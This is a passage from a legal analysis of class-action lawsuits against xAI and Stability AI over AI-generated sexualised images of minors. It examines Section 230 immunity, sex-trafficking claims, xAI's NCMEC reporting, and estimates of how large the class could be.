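An exception for intellectual property probably won't save the right-of-publicity claim either, because the Ninth Circuit limits it to federal intellectual property law.

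### Who created the images

The main dispute will likely be over who provided the information. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A picture can therefore have several content providers, and xAI would lose its protection if it were one of them, even if the suspect was another.

A literal reading of "in part" would leave little of the immunity, since every website contributes something to what its users post. The Ninth Circuit narrowed the phrase in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match flatmates. The court held that a service helps to develop content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Roommates.com had done so with its compulsory questions, but it was immune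 for what users wrote in an open comments box.

One of the court's hypothetical examples fits the Tennessee case well. An editor who corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps the immunity, but loses it by deleting the word "not" from a statement that someone did not steal an artwork, because that edit turns an innocent message into a libel.

The plaintiffs argue similarly that their photographs were lawful until the model altered them. The *Class Action Complaint* calls a generated picture "the model's own creation". Lawyers for Ashley St. Clair, an adult who sued xAI in January 2026 over Grok's pictures of her, address Section 230 directly. The Verge quotes them arguing that what Grok generates and publishes "is xAI's own creation".

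But the editor in the example acts on his own initiative, whereas the suspect allegedly asked for the change. The companies could say that they offer a tool, and that the user supplied both the photograph and the request. They would have some support from the Ninth Circuit:

- *Roommates.com* itself says that a search engine does not become responsible for discrimination when someone uses it to look for a "white roommate".
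- In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the court held that Yelp did not create content by combining its users' ratings into a star score.
- In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), it protected a website that had recommended discussion groups to a man looking for heroin, because the recommendations were neutral tools.

Those comparisons are weaker than they look, because a search engine finds what other people wrote and a star score only summarises ratings. Here, the suspect allegedly supplied only a lawful photograph and an instruction, and the model generated most of what made the result illegal. Similarly, the person who commissions a libellous article and the journalist who writes it are both responsible for it.

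The tool argument would be stronger for lighter editing. If a user uploaded a picture that was already illegal and Grok only sharpened it, the illegality would have come from the user.

By the end of 2025, no federal appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a generative AI model's output. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect poetry written by AI, but the Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have also said that it does not cover generative AI, though their opinion does not bind courts.

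In a case closer to this one, the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued Meta over fraudulent Facebook advertisements that used his likeness. In 2024, Judge P. Casey Pitts in San Jose refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, because it was a factual question whether Meta's advertising software was a neutral tool or had contributed to the advertisements' content. xAI's alleged contribution is much larger, since its model would have generated the whole picture.

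### Grok's app, another company's app and a downloaded model

The plaintiffs' easiest case involves Grok's own app, which the men accused by Jane Does 4 and 5 allegedly used. xAI could probably show that it runs an interactive computer service, and it could argue that returning a picture to a customer is publishing. It would have trouble showing that someone else provided the picture, because xAI chose the training data, wrote the system prompt, decided to allow nudity and ran the model.

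The March theory about the Tennessee images also involves the maker of another app, which allegedly passed the suspect's requests to xAI's servers. That company may have added instructions so that a customer only had to upload a photograph and press a button. If so, the app's maker helped create the picture too. xAI could argue that it sold a general-purpose service that another business used illegally.

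That might help xAI against the negligence claims, but it should make little difference under Section 230. Several companies can each be responsible "in part", and xAI's servers would have generated the picture in much the same way whether the request came through a middleman or Grok's own app.

Stability AI's position is nearly the opposite. If the app's maker downloaded Stable Diffusion and ran it, Stability AI can plausibly argue that other people created the picture, but it would have more trouble meeting the rest of the Section 230 test.

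Stability AI may not have provided an interactive computer service. The statute covers suppliers of software that filters, chooses, displays or organises content, but does not mention software that generates it. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit accepted that an antivirus company qualified, partly because customers' computers contacted its servers for updates. A downloaded model, by contrast, can run without contacting Stability AI.

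The plaintiffs' claims may not treat Stability AI as a publisher either. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a high-speed car crash sued Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not apply, because Snap could have designed a safer product without monitoring what its users posted. The Tennessee plaintiffs similarly argue that Stability AI should have restricted what its models could generate before releasing them.

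Section 230 therefore seems a weak defence for Stability AI, even though the company is much further removed from the images than xAI would be. That distance is a better defence to the claims themselves. A company whose app ran the downloaded model would be in roughly xAI's position.

### What courts decided about Twitter and Apple

The most similar recent rulings concern real abuse material that users uploaded. In *Doe v. Twitter*, someone had coerced a 13-year-old boy into making explicit material over Snapchat. It appeared on Twitter in 2019 and received more than 167,000 views, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. On 28 January 2020, Twitter told the boy it had found no violation of its policies. It removed the material two days later, after the Department of Homeland Security intervened.

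In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred most of the claims by the boy and a second victim, including those about Twitter's failure to remove the material and about search features that made such posts easier to find. It also upheld the dismissal of their trafficking claim.

Two of the victims' claims survived, one over the design of a reporting system that allegedly made it very hard to report CSAM, and one over Twitter's alleged delay in reporting the material to NCMEC. Twitter could have built a simpler reporting form, or reported the material sooner, without changing what it published.

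The victims asked the US Supreme Court to review the case in February 2026. NCMEC, Senator Josh Hawley and a group of 17 states led by Florida filed briefs. The justices refused on 18 May, according to the court's docket for *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp., fka Twitter, Inc* (2026). They did not rule on who was right, but their refusal leaves in place a Ninth Circuit decision that the San Jose judge must follow.

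The TikTok and YouTube ruling shows how hard it can be to sustain claims about reporting systems. The plaintiffs had reported videos of choking challenges and other harmful material, and alleged that the companies' automated tools could not review them properly. The judge rejected their product claim because the alleged defect amounted to disagreement with the companies' decisions about content. xAI could use that reasoning against a complaint that Grok's filters misjudged particular pictures, although the videos on TikTok and YouTube came from users, not from the companies themselves.

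Apple won a similar case in July 2026. In *Amy v. Apple*, victims of child sexual abuse accused the company of negligently using less effective tools to detect CSAM. Judge Noël Wise dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can appeal but cannot refile them in her court. According to *Apple defeats CSAM claims as US judge says Section 230 bars complaint* (Swift, 2026), she acknowledged the "profound cruelty" the victims had endured. But she concluded that a claim about Apple's choice of detection system "requires the Court to treat Apple as a publisher" of its users' content.

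Choosing how to detect users' illegal files is different from generating new ones. Apple's customers had made or obtained the files themselves, and those files would have existed whatever software Apple chose. The plaintiffs in that case wanted Apple to inspect its customers' material. The altered pictures of the Tennessee plaintiffs would not have existed without an image model. A company can meet a duty not to make such pictures without reviewing anything its users have published.

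The plaintiffs' lawyers blur this distinction by listing prompt filters, output classifiers and hash matching among the safeguards xAI should have used. xAI could reply that choosing a classifier is the same kind of decision as Apple's. The better answer is that the classifier would have checked xAI's own output. Section 230 does not protect the articles a newspaper's own journalists write, even though choosing fact-checkers for them is a publishing decision.

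Only a claim based on hash matching, that xAI should have recognised a known illegal file when a user uploaded it, would closely resemble the claim against Apple, and the Tennessee plaintiffs do not need to make it.

### What xAI has argued so far

News coverage of the Tennessee case mentions no Section 230 defence from xAI or Stability AI. xAI may still raise one, and its subsidiary X Corp. benefited from that defence in *Doe v. Twitter*.

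In a separate San Jose class action, four people accuse xAI of generating sexualised images of them without consent. KQED reported that xAI asked Judge Pitts to move that case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. He refused both, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither request concerned whether xAI was immune.

xAI has said more about the creation of images in Minnesota, where it sued in July 2026 to block a state ban on AI "nudification". AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment theories in that suit. A federal judge left the law in force in September without deciding whether it was constitutional, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

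In the Minnesota suit, xAI objected that the law "punishes AI platforms for assisting in the creation" of protected speech (MPR News, 2026), which could be awkward for the company in San Jose. A company that assists in creating pictures sounds like one that is responsible for them "in part". xAI could answer that a word processor also assists in creating a letter, but that doesn't make its developer an author. That answer would be harder to give if xAI also claimed the pictures as its own expression.

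xAI's lawsuit against a Grok user, whose irony Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) points out in its title, would not help it much here. Showing that a user is responsible for a picture does not show that xAI is not.

### The exception for trafficking claims

Congress added an exception to Section 230 in 2018, after courts had protected Backpage, a classified-advertising website that sex traffickers used. Section 230 no longer blocks a civil claim under the Trafficking Victims Protection Act if the conduct behind the claim violates § 1591, the federal crime of sex trafficking.

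The civil and criminal provisions require different states of mind. Under the civil provision, § 1595, a victim can sue a company that knowingly benefited from taking part in a venture it "knew or should have known" was engaged in trafficking, so a careless company can be liable. Under the criminal provision, § 1591, taking part in a venture means "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" the trafficking.

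In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that the exception applies only if the website's own conduct violates the criminal statute, even if a user committed trafficking and the website should have known. Victims of child pornography and their parents had alleged that Reddit earned advertising revenue from pages where users posted such material and did too little to remove it. The court held that these allegations suggested Reddit had turned a blind eye, which did not amount to knowing participation. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2023.

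The Tennessee plaintiffs need this exception only if Section 230 would otherwise protect xAI. If the judge decides that xAI helped create the images, the immunity does not apply, and the plaintiffs can rely on the lower "should have known" standard. If the judge decides that the user alone provided them, the plaintiffs must meet the stricter standard from *Reddit*.

A claim can also avoid the immunity if it doesn't treat the defendant as a publisher. In *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023), the federal appeals court in Chicago let a trafficking victim sue a software company that had supplied Backpage with business tools. The Tennessee plaintiffs could compare xAI's alleged dealings with the app's maker to Salesforce's dealings with Backpage.

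### Whether the facts amount to sex trafficking

Whichever standard applies, the plaintiffs must show that sex trafficking took place. Lieff Cabraser confirmed in July that they were still pursuing the trafficking claim, but it looks like one of their weakest claims.

The statute defines a commercial sex act as "any sex act" on account of which someone gives or receives anything of value. The value does not have to be money, so bartering can meet the commercial requirement. The suspect allegedly traded the plaintiffs' files for sexually explicit material of other minors, which he evidently wanted.

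Section 1591 is difficult to apply here because it requires that a trafficker know, or recklessly disregard, that a minor will be caused "to engage in" a commercial sex act. The Tennessee plaintiffs did not engage in one; someone allegedly altered photographs of them, and they learned about it afterwards.

The lawyers try to solve this by describing the "production, possession, and distribution" of CSAM as the commercial sex acts. That can make sense when the material records real sexual conduct. In 2021, for instance, a federal judge in California let a woman bring a trafficking claim against Pornhub's owner over videos that a former boyfriend had made of her when she was 16. The cases against Twitter and Reddit also concerned images of real children being abused, but an altered photograph doesn't record any sexual conduct by the person whose face it shows.

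The wording of the child pornography statute makes the lawyers' reading harder to defend. Congress extended that statute to morphed images in 1996 but included nothing similar in the sex-trafficking statute, § 1591, which it wrote four years later. A judge could reasonably conclude that Congress knew how to cover morphed images and did not do so in § 1591.

The statute also requires the trafficker to do something to a person, such as recruit, entice, transport or obtain them, whereas the suspect obtained photographs. The lawyers come closest to meeting this requirement when they allege that he exploited Jane Doe 1's trust to entice her to send him some, but they do not allege that he enticed her into any sexual conduct.

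If the files he received in return showed real abuse that someone had arranged for trade, the children in them might be trafficking victims and could have their own claims against the people responsible. The Tennessee plaintiffs could not bring those claims, because § 1595 gives the right to sue to the victim of the violation.

The plaintiffs also have to identify a venture, which the criminal statute defines as two or more individuals "associated in fact". The suspect and his trading partners on Telegram might qualify, but nothing connects xAI to them. If the March theory is right, xAI and the app's maker had a business relationship, but the plaintiffs would need to show that the companies' shared business engaged in trafficking. The lawyers refer only to a venture "together and with others" and don't name its members.

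Participation requires more than doing business with someone who turns out to be a trafficker. In *Doe v. Red Roof Inns* (2021), the federal appeals court in Atlanta rejected claims against hotel franchisors that had collected royalties from hotels where trafficking allegedly occurred. The franchisors had not taken part in a common undertaking with the traffickers. Salesforce was more vulnerable because it had allegedly given Backpage tailored support as the business expanded. The Tennessee plaintiffs' lawyers describe no comparable help from xAI to the company behind the app.

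The plaintiffs can show a financial benefit more easily. If the app's maker paid xAI for access, xAI earned at least a little money from the suspect's use of the app. Users of Grok itself may have paid for subscriptions, which cost $30 or $40 a month in March 2026. Stability AI's benefit is harder to identify because anyone could download early versions of Stable Diffusion for free. The plaintiffs might have to rely on the popularity that the company allegedly gained by loosening its safeguards.

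Knowledge is a problem here, as it is for the child pornography claims. The lawyers assert, without supporting facts, that xAI had "actual knowledge" that it was facilitating a venture to recruit or obtain Jane Does 1 to 3 themselves. Elsewhere in the same count, they allege only that xAI "knew or should have known" that it was profiting from such a venture. That might be enough under § 1595 alone, but it would not satisfy *Reddit*.

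A judge could dismiss the trafficking claim for lack of a commercial sex act without ruling on Section 230. The plaintiffs would then also lose one of the four federal violations underlying their California claim of unlawful business practices.

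## What xAI had to report, and the cases of Jane Does 4 and 5

The law requires online companies to report CSAM they know of to NCMEC, and the plaintiffs accuse xAI of breaking it. In March, their lawyers alleged that xAI had failed to report violations it "suspected", but they didn't identify any. The July amendment added Jane Doe 4, who alleges that xAI sent NCMEC one nearly useless report about a man who had used Grok to make thousands of images of her.

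### What the law requires

The duty to report comes from 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, *Reporting requirements of providers*. It applies to a "provider", roughly a company that offers the public electronic messaging, or computer storage or processing. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers seems to qualify, and xAI accepts that it has to report. Fernández (2026), who heads xAI's government affairs in the Americas, wrote to the Senate in April that xAI was "committed to our obligations" under the statute. Stability AI would usually have nothing to report about a picture someone made with a downloaded model, because it would not know the picture existed.

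A provider must report once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent violation of certain federal criminal laws, including the three in Counts 1 to 3. It does not have to be sure that a crime took place. It must report "as soon as reasonably possible", though there is no fixed deadline. If the facts suggest only that someone may be planning a violation, reporting is optional.

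The statute does not require a provider to monitor its users or search for CSAM, so a company that actually knows of none can comply by reporting nothing. If the government forced companies to search users' files, prosecutions could become harder, because judges might treat the companies as government agents and defendants could try to exclude the evidence for lack of a warrant.

In a report to NCMEC, a provider must include only its own contact details and the "facts or circumstances" it knows about. Most of what would help police find a suspect is optional, including the user's name, email address and IP address, the time of an upload, and the images themselves. An IP address identifies an internet connection, and police can often trace it to a household through the internet company. Including any of this information is "at the sole discretion of the provider", a phrase Congress added in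 2018, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

NCMEC then reviews the report and must make it available to law enforcement. If NCMEC can work out where the offence happened, it can refer the report to the police or regional task force for that area. Otherwise, the report goes to federal agencies with no local force to take it up, as NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports that year, so one without a location could sit without action.

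Sending a report also obliges the provider to preserve its contents for a year, together with any reasonably accessible files that give context.

A provider that "knowingly and willfully" fails to report can be fined. The U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, raised the maximum fine for a first failure from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. The maximum for a later failure is $1 million for the larger providers and $850,000 for the smaller ones. The attorney general enforces the statute, which does not itself give victims a right to sue or set a penalty for leaving out the optional details.

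### The two new plaintiffs

Jane Doe 4 is a woman in her 20s from Wyoming. Her stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos of her from one photograph taken when she was about 11. Michigan Public reported that xAI sent NCMEC only one report about her, in February 2026, after he made an especially violent request.

That report allegedly contained the original, innocent photograph but none of the pictures Grok had made from it. It also lacked the stepfather's IP address. Investigators repeatedly asked xAI for the missing information but, according to the plaintiffs, got no answer. Lieff Cabraser said xAI's silence delayed the investigation "for weeks".

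Police eventually identified the stepfather and found that he had traded the images online. He died by suicide two days after they charged him with child exploitation offences, so no criminal court will hear the evidence against him.

The photograph in Jane Doe 5's case is from her eighth-grade graduation, when she was 14. An adult relative of a classmate allegedly used Grok to turn it into CSAM and shared the results online. Police arrested and charged him, but much of the material is still on the internet, CyberScoop reported. It is unclear whether xAI ever reported him to NCMEC.

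xAI did not respond about the new allegations to CyberScoop or to NPR, the national radio network whose article Michigan Public republished.

### Why they matter to the case against xAI

Both men allegedly used Grok itself, so the two women do not have to identify another company's app, prove that it had a contract with xAI, or show that its requests reached xAI's servers. If the men had accounts, xAI should have records of what they uploaded and what Grok returned. Even if the Tennessee plaintiffs' images turn out to have come from a Stability AI model, xAI would still have to answer the two women's claims.

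Jane Doe 4's case may also help the plaintiffs answer the argument that a user would have gone to another image generator if Grok had refused. The July filing alleges that her stepfather chose Grok because it was "less restrictive than other AI models". The plaintiffs' lead lawyer told NPR that this information came from law enforcement. The stepfather can't testify, and xAI would probably object to a second-hand account of his reasons. Records of failed attempts with other companies' models would be more persuasive, if police found any on his devices.

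The February report could be even more valuable, because it bears on what xAI knew. The Tennessee plaintiffs have not identified anyone at xAI who knew about their images, but in Jane Doe 4's case, xAI reported a specific user and one child's photograph to NCMEC. A company has to report only once it has actual knowledge, so her lawyers can argue that xAI must have known about an apparent crime when it sent the report.

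xAI can respond that companies also report out of caution, often with little or no human review. Amazon is an extreme example. It sent about 1.1 million reports in 2025 about possible CSAM in AI training data, and later found that 99.6% of them were false positives, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

If xAI closed the account immediately after the report, the report shows that its safeguards eventually worked, though only after thousands of images. If Grok kept making pictures from the same photograph afterward, Jane Doe 4 would have much better evidence for the child pornography claims than the Tennessee plaintiffs do. News coverage does not give the dates of the images or mention what xAI did with the account. The preservation rule should help establish these facts, because it required xAI to keep the relevant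 files until February 2027 if they were reasonably accessible.

She was almost certainly an adult when her stepfather made the images, so xAI can argue that Masha's Law does not cover her. She would then probably have to rely on § 2252A(f), which has no such age limit.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

When the law firm Lieff Cabraser announced the July filing, it said NCMEC had found 90% of xAI's reports "not actionable by law enforcement" because xAI "declined" to include user information. The firm presented Jane Doe 4's case as an example of this.

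The figure comes from a letter that NCMEC sent to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, on 16 March 2026, the day the Tennessee plaintiffs sued. The committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises the letter. xAI submitted over 135,000 reports in 2025, and more than 90% of them, or at least 121,500, were "originally deemed inactionable due to limited user information".

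The word "originally" matters because xAI had corrected the reports before NCMEC wrote its letter. NCMEC staff met xAI about the problem and eventually raised it with X Corp., after which xAI resubmitted all its past reports with fuller information, including locations. Fernández describes a more cooperative company, which "promptly" arranged a meeting after hearing from NCMEC in late 2025 and had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by 10 January 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers did not mention the corrections in their announcement.

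The committee's summary does not define "actionable", but NCMEC makes a similar distinction in its annual report. A "referral" contains enough for police to act on, usually user details, imagery and a possible location. An "informational" report contains too little, or concerns a widely shared image that many people have already reported. The 90% figure therefore describes the information xAI first supplied, not how many investigations failed. Grok did not necessarily make 135,000 illegal images, since a report can also concern a file someone uploaded or an attempt that failed.

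NCMEC's annual report supports the basic criticism, though it does not give the 90% figure. It lists xAI among 12 companies for which more than half of the reports lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. Across the industry, a little over 10% of reports lacked that information.

The committee's summary allows a rough comparison with other companies:

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Problem NCMEC described |
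|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | Over 1.1 million | None were actionable |
| xAI | Over 135,000 | More than 90% were not actionable as first submitted |
| Grindr | Over 111,000 | Only 4% included any location information |
| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | Police could not act on over 80% of those they gave feedback on |
| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | Reports about chats lacked location or account information |
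| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Nearly 1.2 million had consistency or quality problems |

These measures differ too much to rank the companies precisely, and Meta (2026) objected to NCMEC's description of its reporting, but xAI was clearly among the worst. Amazon has a better excuse for its figure, because a picture in a training dataset often can't be traced to a user. xAI was reporting on its own users, and its later resubmissions suggest it had much of the missing information all along.

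xAI sent its report about Jane Doe 4 in February 2026, so her case falls outside the 2025 pattern. According to Fernández, xAI had by then rebuilt its system so that "every report submitted in 2026 contains the enhanced dataset". He defines that dataset as names, email addresses and phone numbers where available. He adds that xAI had also begun to include IP addresses, but doesn't say when. The two accounts are compatible if xAI added IP addresses between February and April. It would still be odd for xAI to resubmit old reports with locations in January and then send a new one without an IP address a few weeks later.

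In April, Grassley (2026) wrote to Musk that NCMEC thought xAI had improved but could do more. In August, NCMEC told Grassley that xAI's reports now included account details, IP addresses and, where relevant, information about the user's prompts, and that most included a location. The Senate committee's list of improvements does not mention the generated images.

A poor report from February 2026 may help the plaintiffs' case against xAI more than one from the previous summer, because by February NCMEC had already told xAI what police needed.

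### Whether a thin report can be negligence

In California, negligence per se is a way of proving negligence rather than a separate wrong. A court can presume that someone who broke a statute was careless if the plaintiff shows that the violation caused her injury, that the statute aimed to prevent that kind of injury, and that she is one of the people it was meant to protect. The defendant can then try to rebut the presumption. This way of proving negligence lets victims make some use of § 2258A even though Congress left its enforcement to the attorney general.

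The Tennessee plaintiffs have trouble showing that xAI violated Section 2258A. Their lawyers alleged in March that xAI failed to report crimes it suspected, but the statute requires actual knowledge. They also wrote that xAI had a heightened duty to make its safety procedures effective, which the statute does not impose. The claim could improve if xAI's records show that someone at the company saw the plaintiffs' images, but if the app used a Stability AI model, xAI had nothing to report.

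Jane Doe 4 has the opposite problem, because xAI did send a report. The statute lets a provider leave out both the images and the IP address, so omitting them does not by itself seem to violate it. xAI's lawyers could even quote *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (2026), in which Shehan, an NCMEC vice president, told a Senate subcommittee on 3 March that the law does not require companies to send "timely, substantive, consistent information". She slightly overstated the timing point, since a company with actual knowledge has to report as soon as reasonably possible, but her statement about substance matches the statute.

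Jane Doe 4's lawyers could argue that xAI did not report the "facts or circumstances". An innocent photograph of a child on a couch does not reveal a crime. If xAI sent the photograph without explaining what the user had asked for, it arguably left out the facts that made a report necessary. The argument fails if the report described the request in words, which is unclear from the public accounts.

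She might have a stronger claim that xAI reported too late or too seldom. xAI filed only one report for about 7,000 images, which raises the question of whether it knew about earlier ones. If its software had flagged some of them and an employee had seen the warnings, the duty to report would have begun then. If nothing had flagged them, xAI may have had a very poor detection system without breaking this particular law.

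The unanswered requests from investigators are weak support for this claim, though they look bad for xAI. Section 2258A does not require a company to answer follow-up questions. Under other laws, police can use a subpoena, court order or warrant to compel a company to hand over records, but it is unclear whether the investigators in this case had one. A court could penalise xAI for defying a valid order, but that would not make the February report a violation of Section 2258A.

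xAI also has a special defence. Under the U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions*, nobody can sue a provider over the performance of its reporting duties unless an exception applies, such as intentional misconduct, actual malice or reckless disregard. Jane Doe 4 would therefore probably have to prove something worse than the carelessness that a negligence claim normally requires. Her best evidence might be NCMEC's warnings in 2025, if she can show that xAI understood them and still sent inadequate reports. The defence fits a company that reported badly better than one that never reported, since a company that sent nothing was hardly performing its duty.

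### What harm a late or thin report causes

Even a perfect report in February could not have prevented the creation of images that already existed. To prove negligence per se, Jane Doe 4 has to show an injury that a better or earlier report would have prevented.

If the lack of an IP address in the first report harmed her, the harm most likely came from what her stepfather did during the weeks that investigators allegedly lost. If he made more images or traded them with new people in that time, including the address might have stopped him. Dates on his devices could show whether he did. If he had already stopped, the delay may have done her little additional harm, even if it frustrated the police. An earlier report could have prevented much more harm, but only if xAI knew enough to send one.

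The victims in the Twitter case, whose reporting claim Section 230 does not bar, have a clearer timeline. According to Forrest's *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc* (2025), Twitter took nine days to remove the video and report it to NCMEC after one of the boys complained. Users reposted it about 2,000 times in the meantime. The victims will still have to separate the harm of late reporting from that of late removal, because § 2258A does not require a company to take anything down. Their claim is continuing in the trial court, according to *Supreme Court Declines Crucial Twitter Lawsuit; Congress Must Step In*, an article by NCOSE, whose lawyers represent them.

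xAI might also argue that the statute protects children, and that Jane Doe 4 was an adult by the time of the report. That seems a weak objection. Congress wrote that one purpose of the duty was to "reduce the proliferation of online child sexual exploitation", and the pictures showed her as a child.

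## Who is in the class and what they could recover

The five plaintiffs want to represent everyone in a similar position, and the size of that group largely determines how much xAI could lose. The fixed damages under Masha's Law might total $450,000 for the three Tennessee plaintiffs, but for a class of thousands they would total hundreds of millions of dollars. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that the class has thousands of members. This is plausible, but they don't explain how they counted, and none of the published estimates of Grok's output directly measures the size of the class.

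### The class definitions

The March *Class Action Complaint* sets four conditions. A member of the proposed class must:

- be in the United States;
- have "had real images of themselves as minors altered by xAI/Grok";
- appear in the resulting "sexualized images or videos"; and
- have a face "and/or other distinguishing features reasonably identifiable" in them.

Members do not have to be minors now. A woman of 30 would qualify if someone used Grok to alter a photograph of her at 12. The definition has no start or end date and does not require anyone to have shared the picture. It also covers pictures that Grok altered through another company's app.

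"Sexualized" is broader than the federal definition of CSAM, which requires sexually explicit conduct. A picture that put a girl in a bikini could make her a member of the class without giving her a claim under Masha's Law. The lawyers blur this difference when they argue that their clients are typical of the class, describing all its members as people whose photographs were turned into CSAM.

In July the lawyers proposed two nationwide classes, one against xAI and one against Stability AI, each with a Tennessee subclass. Lieff Cabraser described the members as people whose real images as minors were used to produce "sexually explicit content", either through Grok or through apps built on Stability AI's models. If the amended definitions use the phrase "sexually explicit content", they are closer to the statute than the March definition was. Someone whose picture came from an independent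 app running on xAI's servers, as the Tennessee plaintiffs alleged in March, would belong to the xAI class only if "through Grok" includes indirect use.

The firm did not explain the Tennessee subclasses. They would let the Tennessee plaintiffs rely on their own state's law if the judge decided that California law does not protect people who live elsewhere.

### How many images, and how many children

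The lawyers cite the best-known estimate, which comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The group took a random sample of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X around New Year and estimated that 3 million were sexualised, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The lawyers write that the sample contained 200,000 images. It contained 20,000, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for The New York Times. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the group's own calculation:

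| Type of image | Number in the sample of 20,000 | Share | Estimate for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised, adults and children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised, likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

The lawyers added a zero to the sample size, making it 200,000 instead of 20,000, but reported the estimates correctly. Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X, so finding 101 such images implies a total of roughly 23,300. In a sample of 200,000, the same finding would have implied only about 2,300.

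The mistake makes the study look more precise than it was. Another random sample of 20,000 might easily have contained 20 more or 20 fewer images of children, so the estimate could range from about 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone.

The category is also broad. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that it included images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, and that the group used an AI tool to classify the images. A spokesperson called the sample "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, so people probably checked the tool's results. The researchers took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Their estimate therefore cannot show how many of the 23,000 images met the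 federal definition.

A bigger problem for the class is that the researchers could not separate altered photographs of real children from pictures of children who do not exist, because they did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests. Some of the children were real, since the sample included a schoolgirl's altered selfie and pictures of four child actors, but the proportion is unknown.

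The number of images is also a poor guide to the number of victims. The roughly 7,000 alleged images of Jane Doe 4 alone would equal nearly a third of the estimated number of images of apparent children on X. X also has users around the world, while the class covers only people in the United States.

Estimates of the class size vary widely with the assumptions used. If half of the 23,000 images showed real children, each child appeared in five of them, and a third of the children were in the United States, about 770 children would belong to the class. If 80% of the images showed real children and each child appeared in only two, the figure would be about 3,100 with the same U.S. share. Nobody has published the data needed to choose between these estimates.

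Another count, by Conger and colleagues, confirmed the overall scale but gave no separate figure for children. They found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They used two AI models to examine 525,000 of the images and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised pictures of women.

A smaller study found fewer children but came closer to identifying real ones. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Google's Gemini model classified 2% as showing people who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud then checked those images by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing, 0.15% of the collection and less than a third of the other study's rate. The two rates are not directly comparable because the collection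 was not exhaustive and came mostly from before the surge on 31 December.

Unlike the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Bouchaud also examined users' requests. Many of the pictures were made after strangers asked Grok to alter photographs that teenagers had posted of themselves. This is good evidence that some of the people shown were real and identifiable. Bouchaud also quotes five requests made under a single teenager's post, which illustrates how quickly images can outnumber victims.

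The lawyers also cite about 800 archived Grok Imagine links, of which fewer than 80 appeared to contain CSAM. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* reported that the links came from a cache of around 1,200, which Bouchaud reviewed. Outsiders could see such a file only if a user had shared its link. The links are evidence that Grok's app and website produced far worse material than Grok did on X, but nobody can use them to estimate a national total.

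Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported two more findings. The AI-detection company Copyleaks counted roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, which it called a conservative estimate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's figures imply about 190 sexualised images a minute, but these include images of invented or consenting people. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, found that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, but this finding doesn't show how often it happened.

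All of these counts leave out pictures that other companies' apps made with xAI's model. Most also cover only a few days, whereas the March class has no time limit. The class could therefore be much larger than the figures for X suggest. xAI's own records would be far better evidence than these counts.

### Whether a judge would certify the class

To have a class certified, the plaintiffs must show with evidence, not just allege, that they meet the requirements of Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure.

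The plaintiffs have two encouraging precedents, though neither binds the San Jose judge. In late 2023, federal judges in California and Alabama certified nearly identical classes of people who had appeared in CSAM on Pornhub and related websites, according to Bloomberg Law's *Second Pornhub Sex-Trafficking Case Certified as Class Action* (2023). Judge L. Scott Coogler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama gave detailed reasons in his *Memorandum of Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Class Certification* (2023).

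**Numerosity.** Coogler noted that a class of more than 40 members is generally large enough, so the Tennessee plaintiffs can meet this test without proving thousands of members. He relied on the 20,000 reports of apparent CSAM that Pornhub's owners had sent to NCMEC. The Tennessee plaintiffs could point to xAI's 135,000 reports from 2025, although some of those may not concern images that Grok made.

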